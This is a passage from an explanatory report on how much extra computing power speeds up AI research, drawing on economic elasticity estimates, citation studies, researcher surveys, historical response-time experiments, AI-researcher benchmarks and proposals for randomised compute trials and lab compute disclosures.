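With this change, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make researchers and frontier-scale experiments perfect complements, so adding more of only one would achieve nothing. A software intelligence explosion could then happen only if each improvement made the next so much easier that human researchers could start the explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

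The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the economic model, and they can't show which model is right. That depends on how well small experiments predict results in large AI models, which varies a lot between innovations.

The data have serious weaknesses. The headcounts include staff who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The biggest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time. They relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year.

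Epoch AI later estimated a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with about nine times as much research and development compute outside the final training runs as in them. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimated elasticity if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over the years. The assumption is especially damaging in the second model, because it fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments in advance. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

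They repeated the analysis with fewer years of data, with DeepMind alone and with other measures of wages and prices. The second model always gave an elasticity close to or below zero. The simpler model usually gave one between 1.5 and 2.8, but a different way of calculating compute prices reduced it to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers mild complements.

Compute per employee could also have risen for reasons unrelated to prices. Companies discovered that larger models worked much better and raised billions of dollars to build them while chips were becoming cheaper. The simple model would count the whole increase as a response to prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls their findings inconclusive and suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute instead.

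### Computer vision and other sciences

Data on individual AI models provide a larger sample than data on companies. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used 136 results from two computer-vision tasks: naming the object in a photograph and locating objects within one. For each published model, they estimated its training compute and how much it improved on the models researchers were then using for comparison. To measure the researchers' skill, they trained a neural network on 49,251 papers to predict a paper's citations and the quality of its journal from its authors' records.

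Besiroglu and colleagues then compared models from the same year. A 1% increase in compute was associated with a 0.11% to 0.25% larger improvement, and a 1% increase in the skill measure with a 0.25% to 0.35% larger improvement. At those rates, ten times the compute would bring 1.3 to 1.8 times the progress. The two effects total less than 1%, so increasing both inputs tenfold would bring much less than ten times the progress. The data were also consistent with an elasticity of substitution of about 1 between the two inputs (the Cobb-Douglas case).

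The study measured the compute that trained the published model, not the compute used in the experiments that led to it. A team that trained an existing design for longer could therefore appear to have made more progress even if it discovered nothing. Well-funded teams may also have had advantages that the skill measure missed. Both problems would make compute look more useful for research than it was. However, a team that used a lot of compute to find a small, efficient model would make compute look less useful than it was.

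Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a company doing this kind of research should spend 29% to 44% of its budget on compute. Equipment makes up less than 20% of the budget in most areas of US science and engineering, and about 4% in academic science as a whole. They argue that deep learning could therefore speed up other sciences by letting researchers make better use of machines.

They caution that computer vision had an unusually large supply of labelled photographs and that compute helps less where data are scarce, which matters for cognitive science and neuroscience. If spending shares were a reliable guide, a field that spent 4% of its budget on computers would get only about 1.1 times the output from ten times the compute. That figure reflects how scientists organise research now, and it would be too low for a field where cheap computing could replace a lot of human work, as it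 did in tracing neurons.

### The estimates compared

The table shows the output with ten times the compute and the same researchers. The three CES rows use equal weights, and the last assumes that the largest training runs stay the same size.

| Estimate | Key value | Output with 10 times the compute | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | a = 0.2 | 1.6 times | Whatever research companies don't pay to staff reflects the contribution of computing |
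| Besiroglu and colleagues | a = 0.11–0.25 | 1.3–1.8 times | A published model's training compute can stand in for research compute |
| Greenblatt | a = 0.4 | 2.5 times | Researchers can judge how they would work with a tenth of the compute, and gains mirror losses |
| Ho and Whitfill | a = 0.59–0.75 | 3.9–5.6 times | Laboratories choose the best mix of chips and people and can buy as much of each as they want |
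| Davidson | ρ = −0.2 to 0 | 2.8–3.2 times | Low ceilings on the speed of progress are implausible |
| Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | σ = 2.58 | 4.6 times | Companies used more compute because it became cheaper, and research compute was always a third of training compute |
| Whitfill and Wu, frontier-scale experiments | σ ≈ 0 | No gain | Useful experiments must grow with the largest models, and the number a company could run stayed constant |

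## Comparisons between researchers, and what researchers say limits them

The economic estimates rely mostly on budgets, guesses and assumptions about how laboratories work. A more direct approach is to compare researchers with different numbers of chips, or to ask researchers what slows them down. Papers that used more chips did somewhat better on average, but researchers surveyed complained more often about a shortage of people or data than about a shortage of chips. Both kinds of evidence can mislead, because successful groups can afford more chips and people with few chips choose projects that need few.

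### Chips and citations in language research

For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), Chen, Bao and colleagues collected 13,921 papers from 2020 to 2025 from three leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They used a language model to extract the type and number of GPUs from each paper. They checked its answers against people's readings of 400 papers, and it scored 0.879 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and invented entries.

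They then multiplied the number of GPUs by the peak speed of each to get a paper's GPU capacity, using the largest set-up if a paper described several. Only 5,360 papers gave both the type and the number of GPUs clearly enough to be included. Among these, median capacity rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, about the capacity of four A100s or slightly more than one H100.

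The table shows how papers with ten times as much capacity differed from others, after adjusting for topic, conference, year, and the number of authors and organisations. The citation figures cover 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023, because newer papers had little time to be cited.

| Measure of success | Difference with ten times the GPU capacity |
|---|---|
| Citation rank among papers on the same topic that year | 3.5 percentile points higher |
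| Citation rank within the wider field | 1.3 percentile points higher, which could be chance |
| Citations, compared on a logarithmic scale | 19% more |
| Average number of citations | 61% more |
| Chance of being among the 10% most cited | 3.8 percentage points higher |
| Chance of winning an award | 0.9 percentage points higher, which could be chance |

The 19% and 61% figures are based on the same papers. A logarithmic scale gives very highly cited papers less influence, so the gap between the figures suggests that much of the advantage comes from a small number of such papers.

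Chen and colleagues emphasise that GPU capacity was much more concentrated than citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capacity had 84% to 90% of the total capacity and 27% to 32% of the citations. On average, a paper in that group had 21 to 36 times the capacity of a paper outside it and 1.5 to 1.9 times the citations. Some of the economic models would predict roughly this. With a compute elasticity of 0.2, for example, 27 times the compute brings 1.9 times the output.

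They also found that GPU capacity explained only 0.42% of the variation in citation rank beyond what the other factors explained, so knowing how many chips a team had hardly helps to predict how highly its paper will rank. Chips could still be useful, because citations depend on so many other things, including luck, that even a valuable input can explain very little of the variation.

A bigger problem is that capacity does not measure how much computing a team used. A team that runs eight A100s for a month uses about 720 times as much computing as a team that runs eight for an hour, but both have the same capacity. Random errors of this kind usually make a relationship look weaker than it is.

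Comparing individual papers also misses any benefit from writing more of them. If a group with ten times the chips wrote twice as many papers of the same quality, its average paper would be no better cited. The sample also leaves out projects that failed for lack of chips, because it contains only papers that leading conferences accepted.

### The computing that papers leave out

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared what papers report with what their authors remember. The researchers collected 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. Most came from eight leading AI conferences, and about a tenth had been rejected by one of those conferences or withdrawn by their authors. The researchers also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

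The authors gave the number of GPUs for 288 of those 312 papers. Two researchers who read the papers found a number in only 172, and the language model found one in 116. Hao and colleagues could compare the published number with the author's answer for 140 papers. The author had used more GPUs than the paper reported in 46% of these, and fewer in 15%. Comments from authors suggest that some of the extra GPUs ran experiments left out of the paper. This supports the earlier suspicion that Barnett's totals, which came from published papers, miss much of the computing behind a discovery.

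Hao and colleagues then compared institutions. Those whose hardware had a higher combined speed published more papers on average, especially in industry, and received more citations per paper. The number of GPUs, regardless of their speed, had no consistent relationship with the number of papers and only a modest one with citations. Some institutions with little computing power also produced highly cited work.

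Institutions with more chips probably also employ more people, so they may publish more papers without publishing more per researcher. The survey recorded how long each project took, with a median of 123 days. Comparing project length with the number of GPUs would have come closer to measuring research speed, but Hao and colleagues concentrated on papers and citations.

They also compared accepted and rejected papers at ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that publishes its rejections. Rejected papers had used fewer GPUs on average, but they also had fewer authors, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that a lack of GPUs often ruins a paper's chances, though it covers only papers that researchers finished and submitted.

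### Successful researchers get more chips

Suppose a group publishes a paper that becomes famous, then wins a large grant and buys 50 GPUs. Many people read the group's next paper because they remember the first. The second paper used more chips and has more citations than average, but the chips may not have made it any better. The same thing can happen inside a laboratory if managers give the most chips to the idea that already looks best.

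Chen and colleagues tested part of this explanation. In a slightly smaller sample, papers with ten times the GPU capacity ranked 3.1 percentile points higher. When they also adjusted for the authors' earlier citations and experience, their institutions' citations, and collaboration patterns, the difference fell only to 2.7 points. Past success therefore seems to explain a small part of the relationship. But the adjustment can't account for researchers who get more GPUs because they have a promising idea that no one has published yet.

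Better evidence could come from a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes who gets chips for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. For example, a grant programme might score 1,000 applications and have enough chips for 500. The applicants ranked 495th and 505th are probably about equally good, so comparing many applicants just above and below the cutoff would show the effect of the chips.

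Real policies are often harder to learn from. One plan would give Swiss universities access to 10,000 H100s. Researchers could compare Swiss groups with similar groups in other countries before and after the chips arrive, but if the plan also brings new engineers and collaborations, they couldn't separate the effects of those from the effect of the chips. US export controls reduced the supply of advanced chips to China for reasons unrelated to any one laboratory's ideas. But they affected the whole country at once, so a simple comparison with laboratories elsewhere would also reflect other differences between the countries.

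### Universities and companies

Many people worry that universities are falling behind because they can't afford enough chips. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed argued in 2020 that elite universities had crowded less prestigious ones out of leading AI conferences since 2012, partly because of unequal access to computing power. Chen and colleagues found that research teams with members from industry had more GPU capacity than other teams, after adjusting for topic, conference and year.

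Other studies have found a smaller gap. Hao and colleagues found no strong relationship between GPU use and whether a paper's senior author worked at a university or a company. Companies averaged 8.7 papers each and universities 7.9, although the numbers varied widely within both groups. For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed US researchers in 2022 about their most compute-intensive project of the previous five years. Academics had spent significantly less money on computing than industry researchers but used about as many GPU-hours.

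Researchers who report equal GPU-hours can have used very different amounts of computing, because an hour on a cheap desktop card counts as much as an hour on a data-centre chip. An A100, a data-centre chip, can perform about 4.4 times as many operations per second as an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU common in universities. Lower spending by academics doesn't prove that they used less computing, since 82% of the academics surveyed and 52% of the industry researchers used machines on their own premises, which their institutions may already have paid for.

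The gap has probably widened since the 2022 survey, because the largest companies have added chips quickly. Even in 2022, academics were more likely than industry researchers to report that their need for computing power had grown faster than their access to it.

In the same survey, run by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, most academics did not name computing resources as a major factor that could make them move to industry. Sastry and colleagues had listed the gap in computing power between universities and industry as one reason for such moves, and it may still matter to the minority of academics who use the most computing power.

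### What academics can run

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what hardware they could use. About 60% were PhD students. The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts, Twitter and university chat groups, so they may not be typical. Most could use one to eight GPUs for days at a time, and some for weeks. Only 10% had access to H100s, which were then the newest data-centre GPUs.

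Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's computers at three out of five or lower. One sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs. If ten one-day experiments have to run in sequence, a two-day wait before each makes the series take 30 days instead of ten. Yudkowsky's reasoning about queues implies that extra chips would speed up research in a laboratory with waits like these.

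Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long academics would need to train well-known models from scratch. They timed a few training steps and multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original training run. The table shows their results for Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with the best settings they found.

| Weights in the model | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Four H100s |
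|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 410 million | 35 days | 12 days | 6 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 8 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 31 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 69 days |

Testing one design change in the billion-weight model takes at least two training runs, or 36 days on four A100s. The same test in the largest model would take 340 days. With ten times the computing power, the tests would take about four days and 34 days if the extra chips worked together perfectly.

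Forty-one percent of respondents said their institution's system didn't support using several machines together. On such a system, more machines would let researchers run more separate experiments but not finish a large one sooner. Renting would be more flexible, since 40 GPUs for one day should cost about as much as four GPUs for ten days. But 85% of respondents had no budget for renting. Renting a machine with eight A100s from Amazon for five years would have cost about $650,000, while buying one would have cost less than $200,000.

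Better use of the same chips can also save a lot of time. The billion-weight model would have taken 41 days on four A100s with default settings, instead of 18. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the best settings were on average 4.3 times as fast as the default ones across the Pythia models and GPU types they tested. Someone with the programming skill and patience to find these settings by testing many combinations could get part of the benefit of new chips without buying any.

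Khandelwal and colleagues think that the shortage of chips leads academics to skip controlled experiments, and that this slows the whole field. Their example is CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with captions. Many people credited its success to its training rule, which rewards the model for telling matching pairs from mismatched ones. In 2023, other researchers ran more careful comparisons and found that the rule contributed less than many had thought. The field might have learned this sooner if more groups had had enough chips to run such comparisons. But the larger laboratories did have enough, and evidently had other priorities.

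In 2024 most of the academics surveyed used GPUs to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones. Only 17% trained language or vision models from scratch, and those models had fewer than a billion weights. Ten times the computing power would help researchers more if they did this kind of work because they lacked GPUs than if they would have chosen it anyway.

### What researchers say limits them

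For the CSET survey, Gelles and colleagues compiled a list of about 27,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in journals, and almost 4,000 people with AI jobs in industry. Fewer than 2% of the people on the list responded, giving 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities.

Respondents first described the project that they thought had contributed most to their field in the previous five years. Of these respondents, 90% said that specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to the project's success, while 52% said this about large amounts of compute and 51% about unique data. But every project needs skill, so a high rating doesn't show that adding one skilled person would help more than adding a few chips.

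Another question comes closer to measuring the value of more computing power. Respondents imagined that the budget for their current or most recent project had doubled, and chose what they would spend the money on first. Hiring researchers, programmers or engineers was the choice of 52%, while about a fifth chose more or better computing power and a similar share chose to collect or clean data. Some respondents may have had free use of their university's computers, so they would have had less reason to spend project money on computing power even if it was scarce.

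Gelles and colleagues also asked how often shortages had changed people's plans over the previous two years. Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of computing power. However, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked computing power, while 43% had never rejected one for that reason. This suggests that most people found a way to do a smaller version of the project, though they might have learned more from the larger one.

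Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing projects that need less computing power. One respondent wanted more computing power but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." Someone who does this for years may rarely have to revise or abandon a project, and a survey would then count them among the researchers whom computing power doesn't limit. They might choose different projects if they had ten times as many chips, but nobody knows whether those projects would be better. The same respondent thought there were several lifetimes' worth of good projects that didn't need much computing.

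Answers also differed greatly between groups. Researchers who already used the most computing power worried most about not having enough, and changed their plans because of it more often. Micah Musser, who led CSET's report on the survey, argued in The Hill that AI policy should suit the whole field and not just a few language models, which Musser called "important but anomalous". That was a reasonable description of the field in 2022, when the survey took place, but Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models grew from 2% of those accepted that year at the conferences they studied to 35% in 2024. Since this kind of research often needs more computing power, a survey today would probably find more researchers short of it.

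The researchers may also overestimate their own profession's role in future progress. While 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven AI progress over the previous decade, only 40% expected it to do so over the next. For better algorithms, which researchers invent, the figure rose from 31% to 53%. *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the survey by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, says CSET itself warned that self-interest and self-importance might have influenced the answers.

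### Imagining a decade of dearer computing

Other surveys asked researchers to imagine that history had gone differently. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) told machine learning researchers that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 over ten years, and asked how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been if it had fallen by a factor of only five. Similar questions covered four other inputs, and each researcher answered three of the five, chosen at random.

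| Imagined change over the previous decade | Number of answers | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 64 | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 59 | 50% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 71 | 40% |
| Half as much funding | 68 | 40% |
| Half as much researcher effort | 71 | 30% |

If costs had fallen steadily in both cases, a dollar would have bought about half as much computing on average over the decade. The median respondents therefore thought that having half as much computing would have halved progress, while having half as many researchers would have reduced it by less than a third. That would make computing more valuable than most of the economic estimates suggest.

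But the question was about progress in AI capabilities, so the answers combine any effect on research speed with the gain from training larger models.

The medians also seem inconsistent. The median estimated loss of progress was 40% with half the funding and 50% with more expensive computing. But half the funding would have bought roughly half as many researchers and half as much computing, so it should have reduced progress at least as much as more expensive computing alone. Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual was inconsistent, but the difference is a reason not to take the exact numbers seriously.

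AI Impacts asked much the same questions in 2023, in a far larger survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey had 2,778 respondents, 15% of the researchers contacted, though only some received these questions. Respondents again judged a slower fall in computing costs to be the most damaging change. Less progress in algorithms, which had tied for first in 2016, was now among the least damaging, along with less researcher effort. Grace and colleagues stress that the estimates for the five inputs were fairly close together, so the results don't suggest that cheap computing was the dominant cause of progress.

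Many respondents answered 0%, meaning that the change would have made no difference, or 100%, meaning that it would have prevented all progress. Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question. Elsewhere in the survey, small changes in wording had large effects. Some people gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others gave the probability for particular years. The 50% point was 17 years away based on the first group's answers and 34 years away based on the second group's.

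Gelles and colleagues describe an older survey, from 2019, in which Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts how much faster AI would progress with unlimited computing power. Most predicted at least 50%. That is a low minimum for an unlimited supply, but the result doesn't show how much more the experts expected, or whether they were thinking of faster research or stronger systems.

Greenblatt's poll came closer to the right question by asking how fast research would go with a tenth of the compute, but the answers were still guesses. A researcher who has just waited three days for a GPU can easily remember the delay, but finds it much harder to judge what else would have held up the work if there had been no wait.

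## Controlled tests of faster and more plentiful computing

Experimenters have changed the computer people used and measured what they got done, whereas surveys ask people to guess how they would work with a different computer. These experiments began in the 1960s with programmers and engineers rather than scientists, so their results show whether a shorter wait helps people finish sooner, but not whether it leads to more discoveries.

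### Immediate answers and two-hour waits

In the mid-1960s many programmers still used batch processing, which meant handing a program to the computer centre and collecting the output later. Time-sharing, then new, let many people type commands to one computer and get answers almost at once. It needed more hardware, and critics thought it would make programmers lazy. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) compared the two ways of working experimentally.

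Twelve programmers, with an average of seven years' experience, each wrote one program to evaluate equations and another to find the path through a maze. They debugged one program at a terminal. For the other, they gave written requests to a staff member and waited two hours for each result. A random draw decided which program each person debugged at the terminal. In a second study, nine trainees solved two easier problems. For one of these, they had to leave the system after every attempt and wait for a free terminal, usually for minutes.

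| Task | Average debugging time, immediate access | Average debugging time, delayed access | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations (experienced) | 34.5 hours | 50.2 hours | 1.5 |
| Maze (experienced) | 4.0 hours | 12.3 hours | 3.1 |
| Sorting numbers (trainees) | 0.7 hours | 4.7 hours | 6.6 |
| Cube puzzle (trainees) | 9.2 hours | 13.6 hours | 1.5 |

Programmers did better with immediate access in every comparison, but the samples were very small. For the experienced programmers, the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for how quickly each person wrote code. For the trainees, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 13% of the time.

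The result for the equations program depends on one person. The slowest programmer needed 170 hours, and the published averages and spreads imply that this person was in the delayed group. The other five in that group averaged about 26 hours, which is faster than the group with immediate access. The maze result depends less on one person. Without its slowest programmer, the delayed group still averaged 9.6 hours, compared with 4.0 for the group with immediate access.

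The experienced programmers' hours also include time spent waiting, which they could have used for other work. But immediate access saved the trainees considerably more time than they had spent waiting for a terminal. Sackman and colleagues suggest that someone who has to stop must then "warm up" and remember the problem again.

The computer scientist Butler Lampson (1967) criticised the study of experienced programmers for not considering what its numbers meant. He argued that nobody could interpret the debugging times without understanding how an interactive system works.

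### IBM's studies of response time

In a 1982 IBM brochure, two of the company's employees, Doherty and Thadhani, summarised the evidence on whether a computer that responded in a fraction of a second was worth paying for. When the computer took three seconds to respond, programmers completed about 180 commands an hour, or one every 20 seconds. When it took 0.3 seconds, they completed 371, or one every 9.7 seconds. The computer responded 2.7 seconds sooner, but each command took 10.3 seconds less because programmers also paused for less time before the next one. Doherty and Thadhani's explanation was that people plan several actions ahead and hold them in short-term memory, and a delay makes them lose track.

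Tests that time complete tasks are more useful than tests that time single commands, because a command is only part of a piece of work. Engineers at four IBM laboratories laid out the wiring of a circuit card while the computer's response time varied. Cutting the response time from 0.6 to 0.25 seconds reduced the time for the task from 82 to 66 minutes at one laboratory and from 36 to 23.5 minutes at another.

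At the US National Institutes of Health, the average session lengthened from 32 to 48 minutes as the system became crowded and its response time rose to four seconds. People still gave about 90 commands per session. Even a four-second wait for every command adds up to only six minutes, so most of the extra 16 minutes must have come from something else. People may have been thinking more slowly, or waiting for larger batch jobs, of which they submitted an average of two per session.

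The most impressive result came from a programming team in Portsmouth, England. IBM cut the response time of the team's computer from 2.3 to 0.84 seconds, and the team's next project took 18.7 programmer-months, 39% less than estimated. The program also had fewer than half as many reported faults for its size as the team's previous one. But this was a single team, IBM had also given each programmer their own terminal, and the second project may have been easier in ways the estimate didn't account for.

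IBM also sold the computers, and the brochure overstates at least one of the gains. Five planners who normally completed 99 commands an hour completed 336 an hour during a half-day trial of a faster system. The brochure gives this as an increase of 339%, but the correct figure is 239%.

These studies suggest that the earlier worked example, in which a researcher runs ten experiments in sequence, could understate the benefit of faster computing. The example gives each experiment one day of thought, however long the computer takes. If people think faster when they don't lose track of what they were doing, a faster computer also shortens the thinking. But this probably applies only to short waits. Someone who waits three days for a result will turn to other things, and will still do so if the wait falls to seven hours. The extra benefit should appear mainly when a job that took minutes takes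 seconds, such as refitting a simple model of learning or checking whether new code runs.

### Good judgement in place of chips

*TasteVal* holds computing power fixed and varies who decides how to use it. Its eight open-ended AI research tasks include choosing training text for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. A person or an AI system acts as the researcher and describes experiments in words. The same coding agent, based on Opus 4.8, writes and runs every experiment, so the researcher's programming skill doesn't matter. Each attempt gets one H100 and ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

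Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task, and the best expert attempt served as the baseline. If that expert reached a certain score after 40 chip-hours and a model reached it after 20, the model counts as twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its advantage over a typical expert was presumably larger.

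Better choice of experiments can therefore substitute for computing power. On these tasks, replacing the best expert with Opus 5.5 helped about as much as using a chip 2.3 times as fast. The gain may not equal that from having 2.3 times as many chips, because extra chips let a researcher run more experiments at once but don't add rounds of learning from the results.

This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). OpenAI's computing capacity doubled about every six months in 2024 and 2025. If both rates continued and carried over to large experiments, what a laboratory can learn from its chips would grow faster through better judgement than through new chips. But the quality of the final result, regardless of how quickly a model reached it, has doubled only about every 15 months.

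Good judgement also helps researchers manage with fewer chips and make use of extra ones. The best experts matched the final score of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, with only about 7% of its chip time. Giving o1 ten times the chip time would probably not have closed the gap, because older models often just adjusted the settings of their first working solution. Newer models do better, but only 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts improved at all in the last ten of their 40 chip-hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

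These results all come from problems that can be scored quickly and reliably, which is not true of much research. When the test's designers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by about half, although with so few tasks that could be chance. None of 540 final answers from models contained a major component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' answers. *TasteVal* therefore provides little evidence on whether judgement can replace computing power in the search for something like the Transformer.

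### Changing the assistant but not the chips

The randomised trial closest to the question so far is a November 2026 pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants spent eight hours of active work making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6, as an assistant. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

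The pilot varied the AI assistant, not the research compute, so the 1.8 is not an estimate of the effect of more chips. But the method would suit that question well. Everyone works on the same problem, so nobody can avoid a compute shortage by choosing an easier project. The result is also measured in hours of human work, which is close to research productivity.

### A trial with random compute budgets

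Ho and Whitfill had to estimate the compute elasticity from laboratories' spending. They propose a trial that would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much they discover. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a trial. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) predicts from current trends, not from a trial, that two equally able researchers with unequal budgets for running AI models will produce unequal bodies of work.

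A small version might give 80 AI researchers the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster without losing accuracy. Half, chosen at random, would have one H100 for 40 hours, and the other half would have ten H100s for the same time. Everyone would have the same coding agent and the same number of working hours. The organisers would repeat each final measurement several times, because some apparent gains are luck. They would also measure progress on a logarithmic scale, because successive speed-ups multiply.

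The cost of the trial can be roughly estimated from *TasteVal*, in which an average expert attempt cost $9,123, including pay at $119 an hour. Only $100 of that was for chips (40 chip-hours at $2.50 each), so ten times the chips would add $900 per attempt. The whole trial would cost about $766,000, including $44,000 for chips.

The trial's precision depends on how much researchers differ. If their progress typically varies by a factor of two in either direction, a trial with 40 people in each group would measure the compute elasticity to within about 0.13 either way, which is enough to tell 0.2 from 0.4 or 0.67. If progress varies by a factor of three, the margin grows to 0.21, and the trial could no longer reliably tell 0.2 from 0.4. Variation that large is possible, since the slowest of the 1960s programmers took 28 times as long as the fastest on the equations program. Having each person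 solve two problems, one with each budget, would reduce the margin.

A third group could get ten chips but have to use them all on one experiment at a time. Comparing it with the other two would show whether researchers benefit more from getting results sooner or from running more experiments at once.

Finding enough people looks feasible. Wijk, Lin and colleagues recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts at the AI research problems in a test called RE-Bench. Getting people to join and stay in the trial may be harder. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many software developers refused to join a study that would require them to do some tasks without AI. AI probably helped those developers most, so the study probably underestimated its benefit. Researchers who rely on many chips might likewise refuse to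 risk ending up with one, which would make computing power look less useful than it is. The organisers also couldn't hide from participants which group they were in, and people unhappy with their group might give up early or work harder to compensate.

Using AI systems as the researchers would avoid these problems and cost much less. An attempt by Opus 5.5 at a *TasteVal* task cost $282, so 80 attempts with the same two budgets would cost about $59,000 if chip time were the only added cost of the extra experiments. The results would apply to automated researchers, which may soon matter more than people for the pace of AI research, but they might not apply to people.

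### The cost of tests at frontier scale

The biggest weakness of such a trial is that its experiments are small. Even the larger budget, 400 chip-hours, provides at most about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The trial could not show how often researchers miss an idea because it helps only in large models. If finding such ideas is the main advantage of having more chips, the trial would greatly underestimate that advantage.

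Larger experiments become unaffordable. A test at 1% of the size of the final training run for DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, would take about 28,000 chip-hours, or $70,000 at the same price. If each of the 40 researchers in one group ran ten such tests and each of the 40 in the other ran 100, the chip time would cost about $307 million. Full-size tests would cost a hundred times as much, and newer models may need larger runs.

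A large AI company could run the trial more cheaply because it already has the chips. Each quarter it might divide a tenth of its research compute among teams by lottery, then compare what the teams achieved over the following year. The company would lose only what its managers would have gained by allocating that tenth better than the lottery did. Unlike participants in an 80-person trial lasting a few days, teams could choose their own problems and would have time to learn to use a larger budget. But colleagues share results, so teams that lost the lottery would benefit from the winners' experiments, and the trial would underestimate the effect of extra compute. The company would also have good reason to keep the result secret, since competitors could use it to decide whether to spend their money on chips or on people.

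## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies know how many chips their researchers use and how quickly their models improve, while outsiders mostly have to guess. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed some of this information. The public has no year-by-year record of both research compute and research output, so estimates of how much computing power speeds up research still depend on assumptions.

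### How companies divide their chips

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

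These totals include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI also can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, so outsiders can't calculate a compute elasticity for Anthropic from its spending the way Ho and Whitfill did for AI laboratories in general.

In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how much of their research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their compute. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development (R&D) used about 12% of its R&D compute between July 13 and 20, and that safety work used about 6% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026)). Because these estimates cover only one week, they don't show whether either share is growing.

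*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and have an independent auditor check the totals. The sorting is difficult because one job can serve several purposes. Inference inside a company includes coding agents, safety tests and the practice attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding successful attempts.

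Larsen and Dean suggest using such disclosures to slow AI down by letting companies use at most 15% of their compute for research that makes AI more capable. They estimate that a limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their hypothetical company, this research initially takes 64% of the chips. If the compute elasticity were 0.45, cutting experiments from 64% to 15% of the chips would slow research to about half its former pace. The real effect could be larger, because the limit would also apply to the chips that run research agents.

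### Compute per researcher

Meta has used computing power to recruit. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta's new Superintelligence Labs would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher". He told The Information that the people he was recruiting wanted the fewest employees reporting to them and the most GPUs.

The Cobb-Douglas formula helps to explain the appeal. Dividing both sides by the number of researchers gives:

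output per researcher = A × (K / L)^a

K / L is compute per researcher. If a is 0.4, a researcher who moves to a laboratory with ten times as much compute per researcher will produce 2.5 times as much, provided that the laboratories are otherwise equally productive.

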